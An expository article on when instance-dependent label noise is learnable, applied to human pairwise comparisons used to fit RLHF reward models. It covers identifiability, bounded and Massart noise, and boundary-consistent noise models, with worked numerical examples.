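# Assumptions that make instance-dependent label noise learnable, and whether they hold for human comparisons of language-model responses

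## Flip rates that vary between examples, and why noisy labels alone do not reveal them

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning system. Most such systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and people get tired, misread instructions or face examples that nobody could label with confidence. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of corrupted labels in real-world datasets ranges from 8.0% to 38.5%.

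Nearly all the theory of learning from noisy labels concerns classification, such as deciding whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. Developers of language models also rely on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, A and B, and an annotator's label for which response is better. The noisy label is the one the annotator gives. The true label is the one the learner should recover, which for a comparison is the response that is better by some stated standard. The flip rate is the probability that the two labels differ.

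Label noise is fairly easy to handle in theory when every example has the same flip rate. It is harder when the rate varies between examples, because a learner who sees only noisy labels cannot tell a hard example from a badly labelled one.

### Comparisons, reward models and the Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually train a language model on comparisons with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model to these comparisons, which gives each response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

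To get from comparisons to scores, developers need a rule that links the two, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r and that

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function of the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives A 50% of the votes, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score leaves these percentages unchanged. In the textbook account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

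The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about how votes arise. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data and argue that a set of comparisons encodes the probability that A beats B given the prompt and the pair. This probability is the vote share, the chance that an annotator's label favours the first option. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Bradley–Terry training recovers the vote shares exactly if some set of scores could have produced them. Otherwise it settles on the closest fit that scores allow. In both cases, the training target is the vote share, which includes annotators' errors.

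### Constant, class-dependent and instance-dependent flip rates

The simplest noise model has a single constant: every label flips with probability 0.2, for instance, whatever the example and whatever its true label.

Under class-dependent noise, all examples with the same true label have the same flip rate. For instance, every cat might have a 10% chance of being labelled "dog", and every dog a 20% chance of being labelled "cat". *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to correct a training objective for this noise. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still describes this older, simpler model as standard in the literature, and adds that it works in practice even where the noise may vary across examples.

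Under instance-dependent noise the flip rate varies with the example itself. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the case of a blurry X-ray, which a doctor is more likely to misread than a sharp one. In the most general version the rate depends on the example and on the true label together. Two functions then describe the noise:

- ρ₁(x), the probability that annotators record B when A is truly better in example x;
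- ρ₋₁(x), the probability that they record A when B is truly better.

With more than two possible labels, the flip rates form a table called the transition matrix, T(x), which lists the probability of each noisy label given each true label.

The class-dependent model is an odd fit for comparisons. The "class" is only whether the better response is in position A or position B, and developers can shuffle positions at will. Different constants for the two classes would describe little more than annotators' bias towards one side of the screen. Dependence on the example is more plausible. An annotator who favours long answers will rarely err when the longer response is better, but will often err when the shorter one is. Both ρ₁(x) and ρ₋₁(x) then change with the pair, and they differ from each other within it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) say in *When Human Preferences Flip* that earlier work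 on noisy comparisons mostly assumed one fixed rate. They call that assumption ungrounded and give each comparison its own rate.

### One vote share, many explanations

Write η(x) for the clean probability, the chance that A is truly better given example x. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the example may leave the true label uncertain even before anyone makes a mistake. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, are explicit that noise in their sense is a further uncertainty on top of this one. A label favours A in two ways: A is better and the annotator gets it right, or B is better and the annotator gets it wrong. Adding the two gives

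vote share = (1 − ρ₁(x)) · η(x) + ρ₋₁(x) · (1 − η(x)).

Anyone who knows both flip rates can run this backwards:

η(x) = (vote share − ρ₋₁(x)) / (1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₋₁(x)).

The division works only if the two rates do not sum to 1. If they do, the vote share equals ρ₋₁(x) whatever η(x) is, and the labels carry no information about the truth. Theorists therefore usually require the sum to be below 1.

But the learner does not know the flip rates. It observes only each example's vote share, which depends on three unknowns: the probability that A is better and the annotators' error rates when A is better and when B is better. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, illustrate this with a vote share of 0.7 for A. A could be certainly better, with annotators erring 30% of the time. Or A could be better with probability 0.7, with annotators choosing B 10% of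 the time when A is better and choosing A about 23% of the time when B is better, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7. The table gives two more explanations of the same vote share.

| What is going on | η | ρ₁ | ρ₋₁ | Vote share for A | Truly better, more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is certainly better; three annotators in ten slip | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | A |
| The case is uncertain; annotators are fairly accurate | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.7 | A |
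| The case is uncertain; annotators never err | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | A |
| B is certainly better; most annotators fall for A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | B |

In the first three rows, a learner that follows the majority picks the right response, and only the degree of confidence is in doubt. In the last row, 70% of annotators err, so the majority is wrong. The usual requirement that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 does not rule this out, since 0.1 and 0.7 sum to 0.8.

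Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines its value uniquely. Neither the flip rates nor η(x) is identifiable here. Hiring more annotators, with each label treated as a separate observation, gives a more precise vote share (0.700 rather than "about 0.7"), but all four rows still fit the data.

More examples do not help either, because under instance-dependent noise each new example adds one vote share and three unknowns. Class-dependent noise is much easier to handle because the two flip rates are the same across the dataset, and two well-chosen examples are enough to find them. Suppose a learner knows of one example where A is certainly better and another where B is. Such examples are called anchor points. The vote share is 1 − ρ₁ at the first and ρ₋₁ at the second. If these shares are 0.9 and 0.2, then a vote share of 0.55 anywhere else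 in the dataset converts to a clean probability of 0.5. When flip rates vary between examples, an anchor point reveals only one flip rate, and only for that example.

Because noisy labels alone do not reveal how flip rates vary between examples, researchers add assumptions or data. Some assume that flip rates stay below a limit, and some that errors are most common where the true label is least certain. Others assume that similar examples, or examples built from the same parts, have similar flip rates. Another group relies on several noisy labels that share one true label, whether from repeated annotation or from neighbouring examples. The rest require a few trusted labels or annotators' confidence scores.

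### Four things a learner might want to recover

Whether noisy data are "learnable" depends on what the learner is after, and papers that use the word have at least four different targets in mind:

1. the flip rates, ρ₁(x) and ρ₋₁(x);
2. the best classifier, meaning the rule with the lowest possible error on true labels, which picks A exactly when η(x) is above one half;
3. the order of examples by clean probability, from the surest win for A to the surest win for B;
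4. the clean probabilities η(x) themselves.

If the flip rates are known, the inverted formula gives the clean probabilities, which determine the order and the best classifier. The clean probabilities do not always determine the flip rates. When η(x) = 0.5, for example, any flip rate that is the same for both true labels produces a vote share of 0.5.

The best classifier is the easiest of the four to reach. Suppose each example has a single flip rate ρ(x), the same whichever response is better. The identity then simplifies to

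vote share − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (η(x) − ½).

As long as ρ(x) is below one half, the vote share and the clean probability fall on the same side of one half, so the learner can tell which side without knowing ρ(x). But flip rates that vary between examples can change the order of the examples. A comparison with clean probability 0.9 and flip rate 0.4 has a vote share of 0.58, while one with clean probability 0.7 and flip rate 0.1 has a vote share of 0.66, so the first looks less certain than the second when it is actually more certain. Menon and colleagues show that one half is the only threshold that stays the same whatever the flip rate. To keep only comparisons where A is better with probability above 0.9, a developer would have to select vote shares above 0.9 − 0.8ρ(x), which requires knowing the flip rate of each comparison.

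*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that something very close to the best classifier is enough for a reward model. They say a reward model has to put responses in the right order, and any rescaling that keeps the order does no harm. For comparisons, ordering responses correctly is the same as picking the better one in every pair. Their argument holds for uses such as generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

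It does not carry over to RLHF training, where the objective depends on the size of the reward gaps. The optimal language model under that objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), up to normalisation, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β = 1, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 20, and a gap of 0.5 by about 1.6. Two reward models that rank every pair the same way can therefore produce quite different language models.

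The gaps also affect training speed. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow when a reward model barely separates the responses that the language model is likely to produce, however accurate its ranking. As the variance of the rewards shrinks, training time grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. In a simplified setting, they also constructed a perfectly accurate reward model that trains a language model arbitrarily more slowly than an almost wholly inaccurate one.

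Flip rates distort these reward gaps. A pair with a clean probability of 0.95 has a reward gap of 2.9. A flip rate of 0.2 lowers the vote share to 0.77, and a reward model fitted to it learns a gap of 1.2. At a flip rate of 0.4, the learned gap is under 0.4. If the rate were the same for every pair, all the gaps would shrink but keep their order, and the rescaling of rewards that developers commonly do would repair part of the damage. When the rate varies, two pairs with the same true gap can get different learned gaps. With flip rates of 0.2 and 0.4, one learned gap is about three times the other, and no common rescaling can fix that.

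Noise in comparisons can carry information. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared what a learner could recover from perfect comparisons and from comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise. Perfect comparisons show only which option is better, while noisy ones also show by how much, because people make "mistakes" more often when the gap in reward is small. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the noise having precisely that form. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that once the spread of the noise may differ between responses, comparisons alone no longer determine both the average reward and the spread. It proposes collecting judgements of single responses as well. An unknown flip rate for each comparison is an even more serious departure from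 the Bradley–Terry model.

### What counts as the true preference

All of this assumes that a comparison has a true label. That assumption is mostly harmless for photographs of cats and dogs, but when people compare two responses to a request for advice, "truly better" has at least three meanings in the literature. A vote can be wrong under one meaning and correct under another.

The correct label can mean what the annotator population would choose. Disagreement then reflects real differences between people, and a vote share of 0.7 for A accurately records that 70% of them prefer A. If the learner is meant to estimate that share, no honest vote is an error, but if it is meant to predict the majority's choice, every minority vote is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels that the same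 rewards would give without randomness. The flip rate in that dataset is therefore 33.6% if the target is the higher-reward response in each pair, and zero if the target is the choice probabilities. Pooling people also has a drawback when annotators are of different types, because pairwise choices cannot reveal what the types are, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports.

True preference can also mean what annotators would choose after careful study. Xu and colleagues use a version of this definition. In their model, a person first forms an intention, which is already random under Bradley–Terry, and then distraction or tampering may flip the recorded label. Hesitation between two close responses is therefore part of η(x), while a slip of attention is part of the flip rate. The vote share combines the two, so it can't be used to separate them.

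In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that careful study often would not lead to a definite preference. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they form preferences on the spot from whatever the wording or order of presentation brings to mind. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for A, or may have no preference and a habit of responding to the layout. In data on human ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and are concerned mainly with value-laden questions. If an annotator has no preference between two responses, a flip rate for that comparison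 is meaningless because there is nothing for the label to differ from.

The remaining meaning is an external standard, such as whether the response is factually correct, the code runs, or an expert panel approves. Under this meaning, annotators can all make the same mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Nothing guarantees that only a minority of annotators do this.

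The definition of "better" therefore determines whether the harsh row of the table, where B is better and 70% of annotators choose A, can occur. If "better" means what most of the annotator population would choose, the row cannot occur, because flipped labels are always in the minority and flip rates never exceed one half. If "better" means what people would choose on reflection, the row occurs when haste leads most annotators to choose the worse response. Under an external standard, it occurs when most annotators choose a fluent wrong answer because they cannot check it.

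## Proofs that assume flip rates stay below a limit

The simplest way to rule out a majority for the worse response is to assume that every flip rate stays below one half. If the flip rate is the same for both true labels, this limit leaves the best classifier unchanged. The more common assumption limits the sum of the two labels' flip rates instead, which does not guarantee that the best classifier stays the same.

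### One flip rate per example, below one half

Menon and colleagues proved that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the true labels if each comparison's flip rate ρ(x) is below one half and is the same whether A or B is truly better.

The proof uses the identity from the previous section, vote share − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (η(x) − ½). Because 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, the vote share is above one half exactly when η(x) is, so the two classifiers pick A in the same comparisons.

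No finite dataset yields the best classifier exactly, so Menon and colleagues also bounded how far a classifier can fall short of the best on true labels, given its shortfall on noisy ones. Picking the wrong response in comparison x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the error on true labels. If A is better with probability 0.9, choosing B is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, which adds 0.8. On noisy labels, the same mistake adds 1 − 2ρ(x) times as much. Excess error on true labels is therefore at most the excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2ρmax, where ρmax is the highest flip rate in the data. If a model is 1 percentage point short of the best possible score on noisy labels, it is at most 5 points short on true labels when ρmax = 0.4, and at most 50 points short when ρmax = 0.49.

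Developers can use an ordinary training objective, such as the logistic loss used in Bradley–Terry training. But the learner must be able to fit any function of the example, and Menon and colleagues warn that the result may fail for a restricted family of models. They cite Long and Servedio (2008), who showed that even a constant flip rate can make linear models trained on standard convex losses little better than random guessing.

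Reward models have their own restriction because they give each response a single score. For example, among three responses to the same prompt, A might be certainly better than B and B certainly better than C, with flip rates of 0.4 for A against B, 0.4 for A against C, and 0.05 for B against C. The majority vote is right for every pair. With equal numbers of each comparison, Bradley–Terry training orders responses by the total of their vote shares, which is 1.2 for A (0.6 + 0.6), 1.35 for B (0.4 + 0.95) and 0.45 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, and more votes will not change that. A model that could fit each pair separately would get all three pairs right.

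Correcting the loss for each comparison's flip rate would repair this example, since the corrected totals are 2, 1 and 0. *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction* (Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand, 2026) proposes such a correction for noise that depends only on the instance. Under this assumption, the learner has to estimate one number per example instead of a whole transition matrix, and the paper offers several ways to do so with little computation. The learner cannot estimate that number from votes alone and needs other information.

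### Why a limit on the sum of the flip rates is not enough

The majority can be wrong even when ρ₁(x) + ρ₋₁(x) is below 1, as with the flip rates of 0.1 and 0.7 in the earlier table. In a less extreme case, A is certainly better (η = 1), ρ₁ = 0.6 and ρ₋₁ = 0.1. The rates sum to 0.7, but the vote share for A is 0.4, so the majority picks the worse response.

For fixed flip rates, the condition guarantees that a higher clean probability produces a higher vote share. Here the vote share would be 0.1 if B were certainly better and 0.4 if A were certainly better, so the correct cut-off is the midpoint, 0.25. In general the cut-off is ½ · (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₋₁). A learner can find it under class-dependent noise, because it is the same for the whole dataset, but under instance-dependent noise it varies from comparison to comparison.

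Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that a limit on the sum of the two flip rates lets one of them reach or exceed one half. He considers this realistic when an earlier model supplied the labels, because such a model can be systematically wrong in part of the domain. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* imposes the same limit on every example because the noisy label should stay informative about the true one. A label that is wrong 60% of the time can be informative, but only to someone who knows it is usually wrong.

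Requiring both flip rates to be below one half works when the true label is certain, but can fail when it is not. Suppose A is better with probability 0.6, and annotators err 40% of the time when A is better and never when B is. This could happen if A is the shorter response and annotators prefer longer ones. The vote share for A is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the majority again favors B even though A is more likely to be better.

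Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out exactly when the noisy labels and the true labels have the same best classifier. If every true label is certain, this holds if and only if each true label is recorded correctly more often than as any other label, which for comparisons means both flip rates are below one half. If the clean probabilities can take any values, it holds if and only if errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels at a rate that doesn't depend on the true label. With two labels, that is the condition of Menon and colleagues, so weakening it requires an assumption about η(x).

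Low flip rates do not remove the difficulty. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, capped the sum of the two rates at a constant ρ and proved that, whatever the method and however many noisy labels it has, some problem leaves it with an expected excess error of at least ρ/16. Their proof uses three examples. One is certainly positive and one certainly negative, so the learner even has anchor points. The third is ambiguous. For ρ = 0.4, there are two possibilities:

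- its clean probability is 0.625, and annotators miss 20% of the positives;
- its clean probability is 0.375, and annotators miss 20% of the negatives.

Both give a vote share of exactly one half, so the learner can only guess which side is right.

Im and Grigas also proved an upper bound for a learner that minimises its error on the noisy labels. Its excess error is at most 3ρ plus a term that shrinks with more data. They describe the upper and lower bounds as matching, and both are proportional to ρ, but the constants differ by a factor of 48. At ρ = 0.4 the upper bound is at least 1.2, which guarantees nothing because excess error cannot exceed 1. The lower bound still shows that capping flip rates is not enough by itself to make the best classifier learnable when those rates may depend on the true label.

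### Distilled examples: keeping only the safe majorities

If annotators can be wrong in either direction at different rates, a learner can still trust a large enough majority. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, turned this into an algorithm. They assume a known maximum for each flip rate, ρ₁max and ρ₋₁max, and keep the condition that the two rates sum to less than 1 on every example. The maxima themselves may exceed one half. They call an example distilled if its label is the one the best classifier would give it, and they prove two rules:

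- if the vote share for A is above (1 + ρ₋₁max)/2, the best classifier picks A;
- if it is below (1 − ρ₁max)/2, the best classifier picks B.

If B is at least as likely as A to be better, η(x) is at most ½. The vote share is then at most ½ · (1 − ρ₁(x) + ρ₋₁(x)), which cannot exceed (1 + ρ₋₁max)/2. A vote share above that value therefore means that A is more likely to be better, which proves the first rule. The second rule follows in the same way.

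Suppose annotators choose B at most 30% of the time when A is better, and choose A at most 20% of the time when B is better. The algorithm then labels a comparison B if A's share of the votes is below 0.35, labels it A if the share is above 0.60, and leaves it unlabeled in between. A share of 0.7 gets the label A, 0.3 gets B, and 0.5 gets no label. The assigned label replaces the recorded votes, including the 30% for B in the first case.

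For comparisons with shuffled positions, the two maxima should be equal, and the band without labels then runs from (1 − ρmax)/2 to (1 + ρmax)/2. A cautious developer who allows for flip rates of up to 0.7 can keep only comparisons where more than 85% of votes agree. This avoids a wrong label when B is certainly better but 70% of annotators choose A, because a vote share of 0.7 falls inside the band. But the band also includes every real near tie. At ρmax = 0.4 it covers vote shares from 0.3 to 0.7, which under the Bradley–Terry model without further errors means every pair with a reward gap below 0.85.

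Training on the distilled examples alone is not enough, because they include none from the middle band. Cheng and colleagues therefore draw examples from the band at random and get new labels for them, which they assume agree with the best classifier. They then reweight the training set, because the band is still underrepresented. In their tests on handwritten digits (6 against 8), with maximum flip rates of 0.4, accuracy was 82.8% with the noisy labels, 87.8% with distilled examples and 88.3% after adding 20 new labels. On a second image dataset, distilling alone reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 71.9%, and adding 20 new labels raised it to 78.3%. The missing band apparently matters more for some datasets than for others.

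Cheng and colleagues concede that developers seldom know the maximum flip rates. The votes do imply limits, since ρ₁(x) can be at most the vote share for B and ρ₋₁(x) at most the vote share for A. But these limits are useless for distilling because the rules would then require a response's vote share to be less than half of itself, which is impossible. Cheng and colleagues instead average the limits over each example's ten nearest neighbours, which worked about as well as the known maxima in most of their tests. This averaging is a heuristic, and it adds an assumption about neighbours that the original proof did not need.

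### Relative signal strength and the cost of wrong majorities

The results so far are all or nothing: one comparison with a wrong majority breaks the assumption. Zhu and colleagues measure how badly it is broken. Their relative signal strength compares how clearly the votes favour one label with how clearly the truth does. With two labels it is

(vote share − ½) / (η(x) − ½), or zero if this is negative.

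If A is certainly better and gets 70% of the votes, the signal strength is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The signal strength is zero whenever the majority is wrong, as in the example with a vote share of 0.4. When the flip rate does not depend on the true label, the signal strength is 1 − 2ρ(x), the factor in the result of Menon and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues then consider all problems in which the signal strength exceeds some level κ on all but a fraction ε of the examples. With K possible labels and n noisy training examples, they prove that any learning method has, on some problem in this group, an expected excess error of at least

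(K − 1)/K · ε + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).

The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but more slowly when majorities are thin. When the true label is certain, 60–40 votes have a signal strength of 0.2 and 90–10 votes have 0.8, so the 60–40 comparisons need about 16 times as many labels to reach the same error. The first term does not shrink with more data. In the worst case, the noisy labels in the bad region carry no information about the true ones, and a learner that guesses among K labels there is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time.

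Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound of ε plus a similar shrinking term for a learner who ignores the noise and fits the recorded labels as they are. The proof assumes that the family of models contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. Fitting the votes gives the right answer where the signal is strong, because the majority is right there. Where the signal is weak or absent, this learner may be wrong every time, while a learner who knew the location of the bad region, which nobody does in practice, could guess there and be wrong half the time. Once data are plentiful, the guarantee for ignoring the noise is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee for comparisons.

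Suppose that one response in every comparison is certainly better, but most annotators prefer the worse one in 10% of comparisons, while a solid majority prefers the better one in the other 90%. A sufficiently flexible model trained on unlimited votes will pick the worse response in that 10%. No method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee an error rate below 5% across all problems of this kind. Testing the model on more votes from the same annotators will not reveal its errors, because it agrees with the majority in every comparison.

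ε is easy to confuse with the average flip rate. If every comparison has a flip rate of 0.4 and a certain true label, 40% of the labels are wrong and no majority is. An average flip rate of 10%, on the other hand, is compatible with wrong majorities on nearly 20% of comparisons, if annotators split almost evenly on those and never err elsewhere. Photographs with ten possible labels have more room for error, since the correct label can win with little more than 10% of the votes when the mistakes are spread evenly. Comparisons have two labels, and the threshold is one half.

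ε also includes comparisons where the majority is right but thin. More data can fix those. Zhu and colleagues show that if thin majorities become rare at a steady rate as they approach 50–50, the part of the error that never shrinks is bounded by the share of wrong majorities alone, although learning is slower.

Zhu and colleagues' inequality can also keep a bound useful when a few comparisons have extreme flip rates. Suppose 1% of comparisons have a flip rate of 0.49 and the rest have a rate of 0.1, and a model is 1 point short of the best score on noisy labels. A bound based on the highest flip rate multiplies that gap by 50, which allows an excess error of 50 points on true labels. The inequality lets the developer count the worst 1% as errors and apply a factor of 1.25 to the rest, which gives about 2.25 points.

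"Nearly optimal" here refers to guarantees over every problem in the group, including ones where the bad region has no pattern. A method that assumes a pattern, or uses a few trusted labels, can do better. In practice, ignoring the noise also requires a model that will not memorise it. Zhu and colleagues succeeded by ignoring the noise on the human-labelled CIFAR-N images with a linear classifier on pretrained features.

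### Massart noise and the cost of computation

Learning theorists have mostly studied a stricter version of bounded noise, named after Pascal Massart. Under Massart noise, a fixed rule determines each example's true label, and annotators flip it with a probability that varies between examples but never exceeds a limit ρmax below one half. Cheng and colleagues' model allows uncertain true labels and flip rates above one half.

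Each example has only one possible true label, so only one of its two flip rates applies, and requiring flips to be independent of the true label adds no restriction here. A preference for long answers does not violate the Massart condition as long as the better response still gets at least 1 − ρmax of the votes in every pair. With ρmax = 0.4, the better response must get at least 60% of the votes in every pair, which excludes near ties as well as pairs where the majority prefers the worse response. Noise that decreases with distance from the decision boundary is a special case, as *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) observes, provided that the rate at the boundary is below one half.

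Tsybakov noise relaxes the limit by letting flip rates come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that examples with such rates are rare enough. In one version of the condition, at most 10% of examples may have a flip rate within 0.1 of one half, at most 1% within 0.01, and so on. The condition still rules out examples whose labels are more likely to be wrong than right. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) closed the gap between the best known error guarantee and the proven lower bound on error.

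Massart noise only modestly increases the number of labels needed for learning. The standard test case is a halfspace, a rule that adds up weighted features and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. A reward model that learns only a final linear layer on fixed features is a halfspace, because it picks A when a weighted sum of feature differences is positive. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) reports that when no example lies too close to the boundary, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ρmax) over the noise-free case. If the limit ρmax is 0.4, learning takes about 5 times as many labels.

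Every known efficient algorithm that works for arbitrary data guarantees only an error on noisy labels close to the limit, ρmax. The best achievable error is the average flip rate, which may be far lower. Suppose 95% of comparisons have no noise and 5% have a flip rate of 0.4. The best rule disagrees with 2% of the labels, but the algorithms guarantee only an error of about 40%. A rule that meets that guarantee could pick the truly worse response in as many as 42% of comparisons.

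There are strong reasons to think that no efficient algorithm can do better in general. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) proves that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below ρmax, even if the overwhelming majority of examples have no noise. Statistical-query algorithms use the data only through averages, as gradient methods do. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) extends this lower bound, up to a constant factor, to all polynomial-time algorithms. The proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations that cryptographers rely on, is hard to solve.

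Algorithms now need fewer labels, though they remain within that barrier. An ordinary convex loss weights each mistake by its distance from the boundary, so a few distant examples can dominate. Diakonikolas and Zarifis divide each example's loss by its distance from the current boundary, update the boundary, and repeat. For a margin γ and a tolerance of τ above ρmax, their method needs roughly 1/(γ²τ²) labels, where earlier efficient methods needed 1/(γ⁴τ³). With γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is a million labels instead of ten billion.

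These barriers apply to the worst possible arrangement of examples. Efficient algorithms can do better when the examples follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies learners that test such an assumption before relying on it. Nobody has shown that features of language-model responses resemble either the hard cases or the Gaussian ones. The hardness results therefore mean that plentiful data and a correct majority on every comparison do not guarantee that training a reward model will find the right rule.

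## Proofs that assume errors are most common near ties

Besides limiting flip rates, one can assume that they peak at ties and fall as one response becomes more clearly better. This is a natural assumption because people usually find it harder to choose between two responses of similar quality than between a good one and a bad one. Menon and colleagues proved that, under this assumption and one extra condition, ranking comparisons by vote share gives the same order as ranking them by clean probability. A developer can then use the vote shares to tell which wins are the surest, but not to determine η(x).

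### The boundary-consistent model

Menon and colleagues call this pattern generalised boundary-consistent noise. Every example has a score s(x), such as the reward gap between A and B, and the flip rates depend on the example only through that score: ρ₁(x) = f₁(s(x)) and ρ₋₁(x) = f₋₁(s(x)). The model has three conditions:

- The score keeps the order of the clean probabilities. If η(x) < η(x′), then s(x) < s(x′).
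- Both flip rates are highest at a tie. As s increases, f₁ and f₋₁ never fall while η ≤ ½ and never rise while η ≥ ½.
- The difference f₁(s) − f₋₁(s) never increases as s increases.

The two flip rates must also sum to less than 1 on every example, as before. The condition on their difference means that as the case for A gets stronger, the rate at which annotators miss a better A must not rise relative to the rate at which they miss a better B. This condition always holds when the two flip rates are equal.

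The idea predates Menon and colleagues' version. Bylander (1997) assumed that a linear rule determines every true label and that flip rates are equal at equal distances on either side of the boundary. Du and Cai (2015), who coined the term "boundary-consistent noise", also assumed that a linear rule determines the true labels. Menon and colleagues allow uncertain true labels and nonlinear scores.

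Votes that follow the Bradley–Terry model fit the older version of the assumption. If the response with the higher reward is always truly better, and annotators flip the label with probability 1/(1 + e^|gap|), where the gap is the difference in reward, then vote shares follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The flip probability is close to 50% near a tie and about 5% at a gap of 3. The same votes can therefore be interpreted as error-free reports of uncertain preferences or as boundary-consistent errors about preferences that are certain.

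### Why the vote share keeps the order

When each example has a single flip rate, the earlier identity is enough for the proof: vote share − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (η(x) − ½). As examples get further from a tie, η(x) moves away from ½ and ρ(x) falls. Both factors therefore grow in size, and the vote share moves further from ½ on the same side.

With two flip rates, write u(s) for the clean probability at score s and v(s) for the vote share. If the functions are smooth, the slope of the vote share is

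v′ = (1 − f₁ − f₋₁) · u′ + f₋₁′ · (1 − u) − f₁′ · u.

The first term is never negative, because the flip rates sum to less than 1 and u does not fall as s rises. The condition on the difference gives f₁′ ≤ f₋₁′, so the remaining terms sum to at least f₋₁′ · (1 − 2u). This product is never negative, because both factors are at least zero where B is ahead and at most zero where A is ahead. The vote share therefore never falls as the score rises, and it strictly rises wherever the clean probability does.

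Menon and colleagues prove the result without assuming smoothness, and they also bound how much label noise can shrink the difference between two examples. Let ρmax be half the largest sum of the two flip rates. Two examples whose clean probabilities differ by 0.2 then differ in vote share by at least 0.2 · (1 − 2ρmax), which is 0.04 when ρmax is 0.4.

The condition on the difference is necessary. In one of their counterexamples, annotators always choose A when it is better, but when the score favours B, they miss a better B at a fixed rate. If that rate is 40% and the clean probabilities follow Bradley–Terry, a pair with a gap of −1 (η = 0.27) gets a vote share of 0.56 for A, while a pair with a gap of 0.2 (η = 0.55) gets 0.55. A therefore gets a slightly larger vote share in the pair it would probably lose without the noise.

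### Ranking, and learning with an unknown link

The usual measure of ranking quality is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random example whose true label is A above a random example whose true label is B, with ties counting half. Ordering examples by clean probability gives the highest possible AUC. Since the vote share puts examples in the same order, a model with the best possible AUC on noisy labels also has the best possible AUC on true labels.

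Menon and colleagues show that a model's shortfall on true labels is at most its shortfall on noisy labels multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρmax), the same factor as for classification, and by a ratio that depends on how common each label is. In comparisons with shuffled positions, A is truly better half the time, so that ratio is at most 1.

To get close to the best noisy AUC, the learner has to fit the vote shares without knowing the link function, the curve that relates them to the score. Even a developer who knew that clean probabilities follow the logistic curve would not know the link function for the votes, because that function also depends on the flip rates.

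Menon and colleagues use the Isotron, an algorithm that Kalai and Sastry published in 2009, for scores that are weighted sums of features. Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*, give a version that can reuse the same training data in every round. It starts with all weights at zero and alternates two steps:

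1. Score every example with the current weights. Among all curves that never fall and never rise too steeply, find the one that predicts the labels from the scores with the smallest squared error.
2. For every example, multiply its features by the label minus the curve's prediction. Add the average of these products to the weights.

The developer runs many rounds and keeps the result with the lowest error on held-out labels. For comparisons, the features are response A's minus response B's, so the method could train the final linear layer of a reward model.

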